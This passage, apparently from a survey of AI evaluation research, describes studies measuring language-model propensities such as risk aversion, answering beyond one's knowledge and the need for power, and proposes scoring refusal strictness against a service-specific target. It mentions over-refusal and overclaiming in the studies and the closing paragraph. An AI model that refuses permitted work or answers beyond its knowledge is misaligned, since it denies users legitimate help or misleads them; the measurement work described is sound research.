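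Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method by instructing 12 models to lean towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. The estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.9 or more in most cases. Adding propensities to capability information raised the AUC for predicting correct answers by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the predictor's training data. The gain was close to zero on benchmarks included in that data.

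Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the approach to 28 propensities, from conscientiousness to the need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 items to fit intended bands on a seven-level scale, and another judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The judged and intended bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%. This comparison checks the items but does not yet measure any model.

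A suite could score each model's refusal strictness by its distance from a target level, because a model can refuse too little or too much. The target would depend on the service, since a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers should not refuse the same requests.
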